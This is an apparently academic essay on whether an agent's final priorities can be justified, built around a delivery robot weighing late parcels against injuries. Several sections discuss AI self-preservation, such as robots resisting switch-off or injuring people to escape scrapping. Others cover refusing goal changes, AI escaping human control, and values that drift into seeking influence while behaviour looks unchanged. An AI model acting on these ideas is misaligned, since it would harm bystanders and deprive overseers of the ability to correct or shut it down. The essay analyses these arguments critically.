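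Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is very different from chess. Anyone who plays chess, gives it up or wonders whether to learn it is acting, so all other games take place within agency. Nobody can step outside agency to assess it, either. A woman who wonders whether chess is worth her time has to stop thinking about chess moves and think about her life, but if she wonders whether to be an agent, she is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. She can leave agency for a night by taking a sleeping pill, but she has to act to take it, and she does so for a reason. Ferrero accepts that some beings are wholly indifferent to the standards of agency, but he holds that they don't raise objections. Even if one happened to utter the words of Enoch's article, it wouldn't threaten his view, because it wouldn't be making an argument.

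Enoch's fallback argument is that someone who can't stop being an agent might still take part half-heartedly, without accepting the aim as her own. Ferrero answers that people can pretend to play chess, perhaps at gunpoint, but nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself acting.

This shows at most that we can't argue against agency without exercising it. Enoch offers the analogy of a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. She is inconsistent, but her argument might still be sound, which would be a problem for other philosophers. Ferrero also grants that someone who reflects on agency may not find it justified, even though all such reflection takes place within agency.

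Paakkunainen's reply is more convincing because it addresses the question itself rather than who can ask it. She accepts that the question makes sense and that there may be no reason to be an agent, but points out that what makes something a reason needn't itself be a reason or depend on a further one. A tomato is red because of how its skin reflects light, and we don't look for something else red to explain this. Similarly, facts about agency might make it true that we have reasons to do various things, even if we have no reason to be agents. A reason to be an agent wouldn't help the constitutivist either. If it came from outside agency, constitutivism would be incomplete, and if it came from agency, the constitutivist would still have to explain how agency produces reasons.

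Constitutivists need to give that explanation regardless of Enoch's objection. Paakkunainen sketches one, suggesting that reasons are the things good deliberation takes into account, and that good deliberation might just be deliberation that meets the standards of agency. But a jewel thief can deliberate very well *as a thief* without responding to reasons he really has, so constitutivists need to show that someone who deliberates well *as an agent* does respond to the reasons they have. Paakkunainen proposes taking an account of agency that we find plausible on other grounds and checking whether it matches our firmest judgments about what people have reason to do. A close match would be evidence for it, at least for those of us who share the judgments. This evidence would not persuade Caligula, who doesn't share them, but Paakkunainen thinks a philosophical theory can be true without convincing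 every well-informed sceptic.

### Late parcels and injuries again

Suppose that one of these accounts is right. Could the delivery robot use it to decide between the crowded square and the slow route?

Suppose we apply Korsgaard's account to the principle that couriers should use the fast route. If every courier did so, 10,000 trips would bring 9,500 punctual parcels and 10 injuries. If they all used the slow route, the same number of trips would bring 6,000 punctual parcels and one injury. So the fast route gains 3,500 punctual parcels but causes nine more injuries, or about 389 parcels per additional injury. This is the same ratio we had for a single trip, because imagining that everyone follows the principle multiplies the parcels and the injuries by the same number. We still need to know whether an injury is worse than 389 late parcels.

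A Kantian would object that the test is whether everyone could will a principle, not a way of adding up results. This test does exclude some priorities. For example, a robot that knocked people down whenever they were in its way would be acting on a principle that those people couldn't accept. But every trip through a public place carries some risk, so a principle that excluded all risk would exclude deliveries. Many values of *w* lie between these extremes, and it is hard to see how the test could select one.

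Velleman's norm depends on what the robot is already like. The slow route makes more sense to a robot that knows itself to be a careful courier, and the fast route to one that knows itself to be ruthless. Katsafanas's first aim could cast doubt on a weight that an engineer typed in without much thought, but a weight with a better history might be higher or lower. If the aim is to overcome resistance, the crowded square offers more of it.

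Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, lists two problems for Kantian views, one of which is that nobody can derive determinate norms from agency alone. This is to be expected, because an aim shared by every possible agent must be very general, and a very general aim is compatible with many rankings. A more specific aim would settle more questions, but it would also be easier to imagine an agent without it. The robot may already be such an agent, since it plans routes and weighs risks but has no drive to understand itself. Ferrero could say that the robot isn't an agent in his sense, because agents ask for reasons and give them, but that would be harder to maintain if the robot could also discuss its choice of route with its owners. He allows that beings very similar to agents could be a problem for a particular account of what agents aim at, though not for constitutivism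 in general.

Humeans already accept that the means-end rule gives the robot some priorities, such as putting charging before deliveries when the battery is nearly flat.

### What is good for a living thing

Other philosophers think that norms come from being alive. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in new terminology. Aristotelians judge each living thing by the standards of its kind, so an oak with shallow roots is a poor oak. The version of this idea most relevant to machines begins with the philosopher Hans Jonas. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism lasts only as long as it keeps replacing the matter it is made of. It can fail at this, so Jonas thought it has something at stake.

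The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this process of self-production "autopoiesis". Varela pointed out that sugar is food only because there are organisms that live on it. Finding sugar is good for a bacterium that needs it, and nobody had to decide that it should be. Ezequiel Di Paolo noted that self-production either continues or stops, so by itself it doesn't explain how things can go badly for an organism that is still alive. He added that organisms regulate themselves, responding when they drift towards conditions that would kill them and moving away in time. Conditions can then be better or worse for an organism, depending on how close they bring it to dying.

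Unlike the three accounts of action, this one sometimes yields a definite ranking. A person can live for weeks without food but only for days without water. If she is short of both, water comes first, and how much it matters relative to food depends on the state of her body, so her priorities have a basis that no one chose.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen adds an account of how organisms came to track what is good for them. A ball goes wherever it is pushed, but a thirsty animal travels to find water. Evolution eliminated the animals that didn't, and it gave the survivors what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it can kill the animal. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Heylighen thinks even a cell's membrane is a primitive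 selector, because it lets food in and keeps toxins out. Selectors that evolved later detect harm further in advance, so an animal avoids a thorn bush on sight, without first feeling pain.

Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and he doesn't think organisms combine them into a single score. Different selectors respond to different conditions, and the balance between them can shift instantly, as when the crack of a twig makes an animal abandon its approach and run. Likewise, someone choosing a product might care about 24 things, including its safety and how sustainably it was made, but be unable to say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. He thinks we compare imagined futures and let our concerns compete, in something like a discussion inside the brain. If he is right, the robot's fixed value of *w* is a poor model of how animals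 set priorities, but this doesn't tell us whether an animal's priorities are the right ones.

Heylighen says that evolution directs organisms towards survival, growth and reproduction, and treats all three as aspects of self-production, but they can conflict. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. Spawning increases a salmon's evolutionary fitness at the expense of its own survival. We can say that the salmon has its priorities right only if we choose fitness as the standard, and what Jonas and Varela say about an organism keeping itself going gives us no reason to choose it. Natural selection explains why salmon have these priorities, but it doesn't justify them.

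Enoch's question comes up again for people. A woman on hunger strike knows what food would do for her body, but she thinks something else matters more. We can agree that food is good for her body and still ask how much weight that should have against her cause. We can also conclude from self-maintenance that injuring a bystander is bad for the bystander, but not how bad it is to injure them.

### Software that can be paused and copied

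The delivery robot goes to the charger when its battery is low, so it appears to maintain itself. But unlike a mouse that has run out of energy, a robot with a flat battery can be restarted. Someone can charge it the next day, and it will be as good as before.

Heylighen uses a contrast like this to argue that present AI systems have no values of their own. They don't produce their own parts, and data centre staff maintain their electricity supply, which plays no role in what the systems decide. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, does nothing between one input and the next, and its users provide its goals. He therefore says such systems have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. He doesn't think a robot body alone would change this, because a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity.

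In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa reaches a similar conclusion about where AI systems' goals come from. She distinguishes constitutive autonomy, in which a system maintains itself, from behavioural autonomy, in which it pursues goals without step-by-step control. AI systems can have behavioural autonomy. One of her examples is a program that monitors people's mental health and, when the evidence is unclear, overestimates the risk that a user will harm himself. It treats a missed warning as worse than a false alarm, which makes sense because the designers want people to seek help. She argues that even if scientists built artificial organisms that could reproduce, we would explain their reproduction by the aims of the research project.

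These arguments are good evidence that current software lacks the kind of stake in its own existence that Jonas had in mind, but weaker evidence that it doesn't value anything. Children get many of their values from their parents, and on Heylighen's own account evolution gave animals theirs. A goal that came from outside can still become the system's own. A chatbot's inactivity between inputs doesn't matter much either, since a programmer can put the same model in a loop that feeds its outputs back to it.

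Being easy to pause or copy doesn't by itself rule out having a stake in one's survival. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out and stop almost all activity for years, then revive when they get wet, and bacteria copy themselves whenever they divide. But an active tardigrade has to feed itself and each new bacterium has to keep itself going, while a saved copy of a program does no such work. Copying also makes it unclear what would count as the program's survival. If ten copies are running and someone deletes one, the program has survived if we identify it with the code, but not if we identify it with the deleted copy. Unlike a bacterium, which maintains a boundary between itself and everything else, the program does nothing that determines which of these it is.

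One could try to build a program whose survival was at stake. Suppose it had to earn money to rent servers, repaired its own code, and ceased to exist for good if it went broke. Then money would be good for it in much the way that sugar is good for a bacterium. Yet its programmers could restore it from a backup or stop charging rent, so what is good for it would depend partly on their decisions. Heylighen thinks computer simulations of self-producing networks might show how goals like an organism's emerge, and he doesn't claim that only biological organisms could have feelings.

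### Goals that help with almost any other goal

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argue that software will often have a reason to protect itself, even if it has no stake in its own existence. Omohundro's example, from 2008, is a robot whose goal is to win at chess. It can't win games when it is switched off, so unless its designers are careful, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. More computing power would also help it win, and would help with many other goals. Bostrom calls such goals convergent, because agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue them. His list also includes acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent, and keeping one's final goals unchanged. For example, if the delivery robot learned that someone planned to reduce *w* from 10,000 to 100, it could predict that its future self would injure more people, which is bad by its present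 standards.

Heylighen rejects this argument, partly because AI hasn't evolved by competing for resources and so lacks a drive for power or survival. That doesn't rebut Omohundro, whose chess robot doesn't need any such drive. Heylighen also objects that a machine can't examine all its options. With about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, chess has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games, far too many to examine, and the real world is less manageable than chess. Anything intelligent must therefore ignore nearly all of its options, and Heylighen thinks it can do this only with a rich set of values that pick out what is relevant. On his view, a machine that valued only paperclips would never finish listing its possible obstacles, from earthquakes to nesting birds.

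This shows that no agent can work out a perfect plan. But chess programs play superbly without examining every game, and the robot doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to work out that it can't deliver parcels while switched off. Heylighen's point about language models is better. He says they learn from human writing and so reject plans that most people would find monstrous, however useful. If so, a system might recognize that some convergent goal would help and still not pursue it, depending on what its other goals are and how much weight they have.

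Convergent goals are priorities that many agents share, but they are still instrumental. Suppose the delivery robot makes 30 punctual deliveries a day, and that if its owners scrap it, a replacement will take over after two days. If the robot cares only about deliveries and safety, its survival is worth 60 deliveries. If an equally good replacement could start at once, its survival would be worth nothing. Bostrom similarly argues that a program that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, though it would still have reason to ensure that something carries on with its goals. A mouse, by contrast, would not become indifferent to dying if an equally good mouse were ready to replace it.

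Convergent goals also don't determine how final goals rank against each other. Two delivery robots that both face the two-day delay each have reason to value their own survival at 60 deliveries. If *w* is 10,000 for one robot, it should let its owners scrap it when escaping would carry more than a 0.6 per cent chance of injuring someone. If *w* is 10 for the other, it should be willing to injure five people to escape.

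## The view that final goals can be criticised and revised for reasons

A robot that would injure five people to escape the scrapyard seems to have its priorities wrong, even if its goals are consistent and it plans flawlessly. Many philosophers think this criticism can be correct. Realists hold that some things are worth more than others regardless of what anyone cares about, so an agent can be mistaken about its aims just as it can about the layout of a city. Coherentists hold that an agent's ends can support or undermine one another, that none is the foundation for the rest, and that any of them may have to be revised or given up.

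### Pain on Tuesdays

The best-known case for realism is Parfit's man with future-Tuesday indifference, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit designed the case to rule out every mistake that Hume thought could make a desire unreasonable. The man knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it. He knows that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar and has no superstitions about it. He also takes the right means to what he wants. Parfit still thinks he is irrational, because a pain's coming on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

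Parfit later used this thought to argue directly against theories like Williams's. In his example, someone has no desire to avoid a period of agony next year, even after learning all the facts and deliberating carefully, and the agony wouldn't frustrate any of his other desires. Williams's view implies that he has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thinks he obviously does, and that the reason comes from what agony is like. Street, who defends the Tuesday man, accepts that he has no reason. So we have to decide whether it is more certain that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it or that all reasons depend on what agents care about. Many people with no theory to defend will side with Parfit, but he gives a Humean who disagrees little reason to change their mind.

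Suppose the delivery robot's *w* is 10,000 on most days and 10 on Tuesdays. Parfit's objection applies to this robot, since a broken leg is as bad on a Tuesday as on a Monday. But a robot whose *w* is 10 all week treats every day alike, so a realist who wants to criticise it needs a claim about how bad injuries are compared with late parcels. Parfit thought that truths of this kind are often imprecise. Perhaps any value below 1,000 is a mistake, while nothing makes 20,000 more correct than 30,000. Every value that isn't a mistake would then still favour the slow route over the crowded square, since the threshold was about 389.

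### Ends that support one another

Henry Richardson, a coherentist, starts from the fact that most of our ends are vague. When two of them conflict, we often make them more specific instead of weighing them. Suppose a woman values honesty and kindness, and a friend asks what she thinks of his dull first novel. She might decide that she mainly cares about being honest about things people need to know. She would then tell him what she thinks if he is about to give up his job to write, but only praise the chapter she liked if he has just printed ten copies for his family.

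Richardson calls this specification. It could easily become a way of excusing whatever we feel like doing, so he judges a specification by whether the revised ends fit together better and make more sense of one another. If the woman decided that honesty permits any lie that spares her an awkward evening, her new end would clash with her resentment when other people lie to her for that reason.

The robot's engineers could try the same thing by specifying safety as staying below walking pace within two metres of anyone, and punctuality as arriving within the promised hour. If the robot can cross the square slowly and still arrive in time, it no longer needs a value for *w*. But on a busy day the two goals will conflict again. The engineers also made a trade-off when they chose two metres over one, which presumably means fewer injuries and more late parcels. Richardson would have them check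 that choice against their many other ends, but the robot has only these two.

David Schmidtz asks how anyone could choose a final end for a reason, since having a reason seems to turn the end into a means. He answers that some of our ends, which he calls "maieutic" (from the Greek for midwifery), can be achieved only by acquiring other ends. For example, a student may want a career she can devote herself to. She chooses medicine because she expects it to hold her interest for forty years, and in time she comes to care about her patients for their own sake. If she treated them only in order to have a career she was devoted to, she wouldn't be devoted to it. So she has a reason for *having* the goal of curing people, although she doesn't pursue it for the sake of anything else. Hume's questions to the man who exercises exclude this possibility, because Hume treats the reason for an end as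 a further thing the man is trying to get.

The reasons Schmidtz gives ultimately rest on the wish for something to be devoted to. Caligula might share that wish and satisfy it by torturing people, and his ends might support one another at least as well as the student's do. Coherence can therefore justify a priority to someone who already has most of the ends that support it, as people in many real disagreements do, but it gives Caligula no reason to stop torturing people.

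### Why an agent might refuse to change

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, and many writers on AI conclude that a rational agent would never choose to change them. The plan to reduce the robot's *w* from 10,000 to 100 shows how much an agent can lose from such a change. At 10,000, the slow route scores 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 and the fast one 0.95 − 10 = −9.05, so the robot takes the slow one. At 100, the scores would be 0.59 and 0.85, so it would take the fast one. By its present standards, the change would lower its score by 8.65 points a trip, and it should refuse.

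The same holds for any utility function *U* and any proposed replacement *V*. If *a<sub>U</sub>* is the best available plan according to *U*, and *a<sub>V</sub>* is the best according to *V*, then

$$U(a_U) \ge U(a_V)$$

An agent that judges by *U* can't do better by adopting *V*, unless having the new goal is itself useful. For instance, the owners might refuse to switch on any robot whose *w* is below 1,000.

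But a robot that starts at 100 should refuse an increase to 10,000 for the same reason, since its score would fall from 0.85 to 0.59. An agent's refusal to change its goals is therefore no evidence that they are good. The argument also assumes that the agent has already settled every trade-off. If the robot had no value of *w*, it would have no score to lose by choosing one, and most people have not settled how to weigh many of their ends. A person can also revise one end in the light of others, as when an activist decides that her cause has harmed her children too much.

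Defenders of the argument reply that people change their goals because evolution left us with a muddle of drives and no well-defined final goal, and that engineers could build a system without this muddle. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig accepts that this explains some of the changes but denies that it explains all of them, because he thinks no general intelligence could keep its goals separate from its understanding of the world.

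### Totschnig on goals and understanding

Part of Totschnig's case concerns what a goal means. Steve Petersen had asked whether an AI with the goal of making paperclips would still count a bent piece of wire as a paperclip once it had used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it. If it decided not to, it would have no reason to turn the universe into bent wire. Petersen thought programmers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. Scientists define the metre in terms of light, vacuum and the second, and if their theories turned out to be confused, a machine would have to reinterpret any goal that mentioned metres. Likewise, we wouldn't know what to do with an old instruction to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

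The delivery robot could face a question like this if it learned that passing close to elderly people makes some of them too frightened to leave home. If it counts this as hurting them, it will change its routes, even though *w* hasn't changed. Totschnig is right that learning can change what an agent does with a goal, and that its designers may not foresee how. But defenders of goal preservation can accept all this, because the robot is still trying to avoid hurting people.

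Totschnig also makes the bolder claim that a general AI would judge whether its goal was valid. It would understand that a goal matters only because of some value it serves, so it would drop a goal that served none. What it adopted instead would depend on where values come from. He considers four possible sources (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and expects the AI to change its goal whichever is right. He concludes that we needn't fear an AI that makes nothing but paperclips, but also that we can't hope to keep a human-level or superhuman AI under our control.

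The weak step in Totschnig's argument is the inference that an agent who understands that people justify goals by appeal to values cannot act on a goal without such a justification. Hume's man understands the question of why he hates pain, has no answer, and goes on hating it. An AI might similarly regard its goal as a brute fact about itself and keep pursuing it. Michele Campolo, an otherwise sympathetic researcher, objects that Totschnig's position nearly amounts to the claim that nobody can build a general intelligence without following one particular design. Totschnig makes it plausible that a general AI *could* revise its final goals, but not that it would have to.

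### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, apply a related idea to the argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct it as resting on two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think the claim about losing control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, while the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching the goals one has. If so, "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, and the conclusion doesn't follow. They accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

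Häggström (2021) agrees that Müller and Cannon's reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk, but he argues that the case for worrying survives. His argument is stronger than theirs. Dung's paperclip-maker can reflect on its goal as well as any ethicist, but that ability doesn't give it a standard for judging the goal. Escaping human control seems to require planning, persuasion and skill with computers, all instrumental abilities. To defend their objection, Müller and Cannon would have to show that an AI with enough of those abilities would also acquire some other standard for judging its goals.

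### Building an agent that reflects

Campolo wants to give an AI such a standard on purpose. He proposes a "free agent", which has a model of the world and a number for how desirable each state of the world is. The designer chooses the initial numbers. The agent can also perform mental actions, such as recalling something or comparing two ideas, and it learns from experience which are useful, much as it learns to move around. Its reasoning can change the numbers, so it affects what the agent pursues as well as how.

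Campolo explains the mechanism with a robot that initially acts only on fixed rules. Its programmers also make it store the belief that yellow is the most important colour, which at first doesn't affect what it does. Another part compares the robot's actions with its beliefs about value. When this part finds a conflict, it overrides the usual action and rewrites the rule behind it. Eventually the robot chooses yellow shoes over red ones. Campolo then asks us to replace the silly belief about yellow with conclusions the robot reached by its own reasoning.

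This design answers the objection that a new goal is always bad when judged by the old one, because the robot doesn't judge the change by the old goal alone. But the results depend on where the robot starts and how it reasons. One commenter pointed out that sociopaths can learn a great deal about other people's values and use the knowledge only to manipulate them. Campolo expects agents with different starting points to converge to some extent, but he doesn't know how far and suggests finding out by experiment. One of his ideas is to tell a language model what function its training minimised, ask what function would have made it more moral, and train a new model with that function. In related experiments, researchers have had models set their own rewards.

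A sceptic can rightly say that Campolo has only moved the arbitrary element from the goals to the procedure for revising them. But our beliefs have the same problem. Nobody can justify learning from experience without relying on experience, yet few people conclude that all beliefs about the weather are equally good. The comparison would be more reassuring if agents that reasoned well about value agreed as often as weather forecasters do.

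### Finding something simpler behind one's values

People often revise their final goals by finding simpler values that explain them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes this as learning to treat existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and answers questions those intuitions leave open.

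Ngo thinks systematising one's values balances simplicity against conservatism, by which he means preserving one's existing values and goals. Utilitarians care unusually strongly about simplicity, so they accept conclusions that most people reject. Other people hardly systematise at all in some areas, such as their taste in food. The process can also run in reverse. Someone who sets out to do good in general may come to care mostly about one cause, and an AI that values resources might come to value only money if money is the only resource in its training environment.

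A simpler theory in physics still has to predict what we observe, but simpler values can be checked only against the values we started with, and these may fit several simplifications. Ngo suggests that an AI that values obedience and human morality might end up wanting to do what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. An AI that values curiosity and access to tools might end up wanting power over the world. Both would be more coherent than before, but the second would be much more dangerous than the first.

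Suppose the delivery robot came to see punctuality and safety as two ways of avoiding complaints. If a late parcel brings one complaint and an injury brings 50 on average, *w* is 50, and the robot can explain why. But it now has no reason to avoid injuring someone who won't complain. If it had instead come to see both as ways of promoting human welfare, *w* would probably be much higher. In either case the robot would have a single final goal and a calculated trade-off, so we can't use coherence to judge which final goal is better.

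Ngo adds that such a change can be hard to detect. An AI might first be honest for honesty's sake and later be honest because this gains it influence, and its behaviour would be the same until honesty stopped gaining it influence. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. Conservatism gives some protection, since an agent that cares about its present values will hesitate to replace them with ones it would now condemn. This is the goal-preservation argument again, and here it helps us, provided that the AI's early values are good.

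### OpenAI's five values

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

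Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says few people would object to any of the five, but they frequently conflict. OpenAI handles conflicts mainly by ranking instructions by their source. In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), "root" rules come first and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the models, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines that a model can drop if the context suggests it. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. So faithfulness is the foundation, but it doesn't always take priority. For example, a model should refuse to help someone make a bomb, however clear that person's intent.

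OpenAI gives reasons for some of these priorities. It lets developers restrict what users can do because it trusts that developers who restrict users too much will lose customers. Evidence could show that this claim about markets is false. OpenAI keeps root rules few because it expects AI to become as basic to society as the internet, so that each rule will bind an enormous variety of people.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also argues for putting people's intentions above the model's own view of what is good. If the company trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. The new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it,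 but it shouldn't treat its prediction of his regret as a decision he has made.

These arguments depend on the value of autonomy, and OpenAI's reasoning goes no further. It says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom but doesn't explain how much harm people's bad choices would have to do before autonomy should give way. One could add that nobody can yet verify a model's moral judgment, so keeping people in charge is safer. But faithfulness would then be partly instrumental, and would matter less if models' judgment proved reliable.

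Other priorities look more like stipulations. The 2025 version tells a model to do nothing when two root rules conflict, and gives no reason at that point. Inaction is often a sensible default, but it can be dangerous, as when a delivery robot stops on a level crossing. The latest revision also removed the separate sections "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of retiring guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style, and OpenAI probably couldn't answer him without saying more about which values matter and why.

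OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. Totschnig would reject this claim, which Hume would have accepted. OpenAI treats its own trade-offs as open to argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck.

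OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one that it wants models to pursue autonomously. A model could therefore follow the ranking perfectly while having no further reason for it, even though the company had reasons. OpenAI is exploring training methods to help models learn the values behind the rules. A model that understood the reasons for the rules might find those reasons weak in a particular case. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec the model should then report its disagreement and keep supporting human oversight and correction, so it may criticise its priorities but must leave revising them to people.

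## Whether consistency narrows down what an agent may want

Humeans and their critics disagree about whether reasoning can determine an agent's ends, but nearly all of them think it is irrational to hold preferences that conflict with one another. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern expressed this consistency requirement as four conditions on preferences, known as axioms. If only a few rankings met these conditions, an agent could justify its priorities without relying on preferences it already had.

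### The four axioms

The axioms are about preferences between gambles. Write $A \succsim B$ if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and $A \sim B$ if it likes them equally. The gamble $pA + (1-p)C$ gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the axioms in roughly this form:

- *Completeness*: the agent can rank any two gambles, though it may rank them equal. Either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$.
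- *Transitivity*: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order. For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B. So if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some *p*.

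Independence implies, for example, that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B)$$

$$u(pA + (1-p)C) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C)$$

An agent with such preferences chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. The theorem also has a uniqueness clause. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form $au + b$, where *a* is positive. So only the unit and the zero point are ours to choose. (With a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over from one moment to the next, Bowling and colleagues turn utilities into rewards.)

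### Two opposite robots

Suppose a delivery robot has a *w* of 10,000, meaning it treats an injury as 10,000 times worse than a late parcel. A second robot has the same utilities with the signs reversed, so it wants parcels to be late and bystanders to get hurt. The first robot takes the slow route, as before, and the second takes the fast one.

Both robots satisfy every axiom. Their preferences are complete because, of any two expected utilities, one is at least as large as the other, and transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. Independence holds because mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, shrinks the difference between their expected utilities without changing which is larger. Continuity holds because expected utility changes smoothly with probability, so some mix of a better and a worse outcome matches any outcome ranked between them.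 This reasoning applies whichever outcomes have high utilities.

Less extreme disagreements pass the test too. A robot might face a gamble between a punctual delivery and a late one in which someone gets hurt. Continuity requires that at some probability of injury, this gamble is exactly as good as a late delivery with no injury, but it doesn't fix that probability. It is one in 10,001 for a robot whose *w* is 10,000, and one in 11 for a robot whose *w* is 10.

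The word "axiom" can obscure this because it has two meanings. People sometimes use it for the basic values an agent starts from, such as "injuries are bad". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are rules for fitting preferences together, and the second robot obeys all of them while rejecting that injuries are bad. So the fact that rational preferences obey these axioms doesn't show that rational priorities follow from them.

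### Paying for what one already has

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a dean in 1955 who has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up offers more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

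She can avoid this loss if she knows which swaps she will be offered. She can then predict that she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would in effect return her to her original contract at a cost. She likes that less than being an assistant professor, so she stops after the first swap.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first invites her to pay $20 to keep her contract and end the matter. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post at the last step, so at the second step she would take the associate post to avoid it. But she would rather be a full professor and $20 poorer than an associate professor. So she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for free, even though she foresaw every offer.

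This is a good argument against circular preferences, at least for agents that care about money or something else an exploiter could take. But she could fix the problem by dropping any one of her three preferences, and the argument gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

Banning cycles rules out nearly all possible sets of preferences, but it does not favor any option over another. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are about 35 trillion ways to prefer one member of each pair. Only 3,628,800 of these, about one in ten million, are free of cycles and so rank all ten options. Reversing any of these rankings gives another ranking without cycles, so each option comes last in exactly as many rankings as it comes first.

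The argument also depends on how we describe the options. In another of Gustafsson's cases, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and prefers Rome to mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home because refusing it would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless "staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" are different outcomes. But if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, nobody's choices would ever be inconsistent, so Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

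This rule is sensible, but it goes beyond consistency, because it requires a view about what is worth caring about. For example, Parfit's man with future-Tuesday indifference can satisfy all four axioms if agony on a Tuesday and agony on a Monday are different outcomes. We can call him inconsistent only if we have already decided that the day makes no difference, which is what he and Parfit disagree about.

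Continuity rules out absolute priorities, which many people find attractive. Suppose a robot considers punctuality only when two options are equally safe. No break-even gamble exists for this robot, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an injury is worse than a late parcel. It would never leave the depot if staying there were the only way to avoid all risk. Gustafsson admits that his case against such preferences is only "almost a money-pump argument", because the exploiter can charge a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in probability but has to accept a tiny chance of giving something up.

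Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, think engineers should sometimes deliberately give up continuity. They want a shutdown instruction to outrank every other task, so that no amount of useful work could justify ignoring it. Someone can reasonably want a machine like that, and calling its preferences inconsistent wouldn't show that building it was a mistake.

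### Options that an agent cannot rank

The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him. In 1962, he developed a version of utility theory without it. In such theories, a family of utility functions can replace a single one, and the agent prefers A to B only if A scores higher on every function in the family.

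Suppose the robot's family contains a function for every *w* from 100 to 1,000. The fast route scores higher when *w* is 100, and the slow route scores higher when *w* is 1,000. The functions rank the routes differently, so the robot has no preference between the routes.

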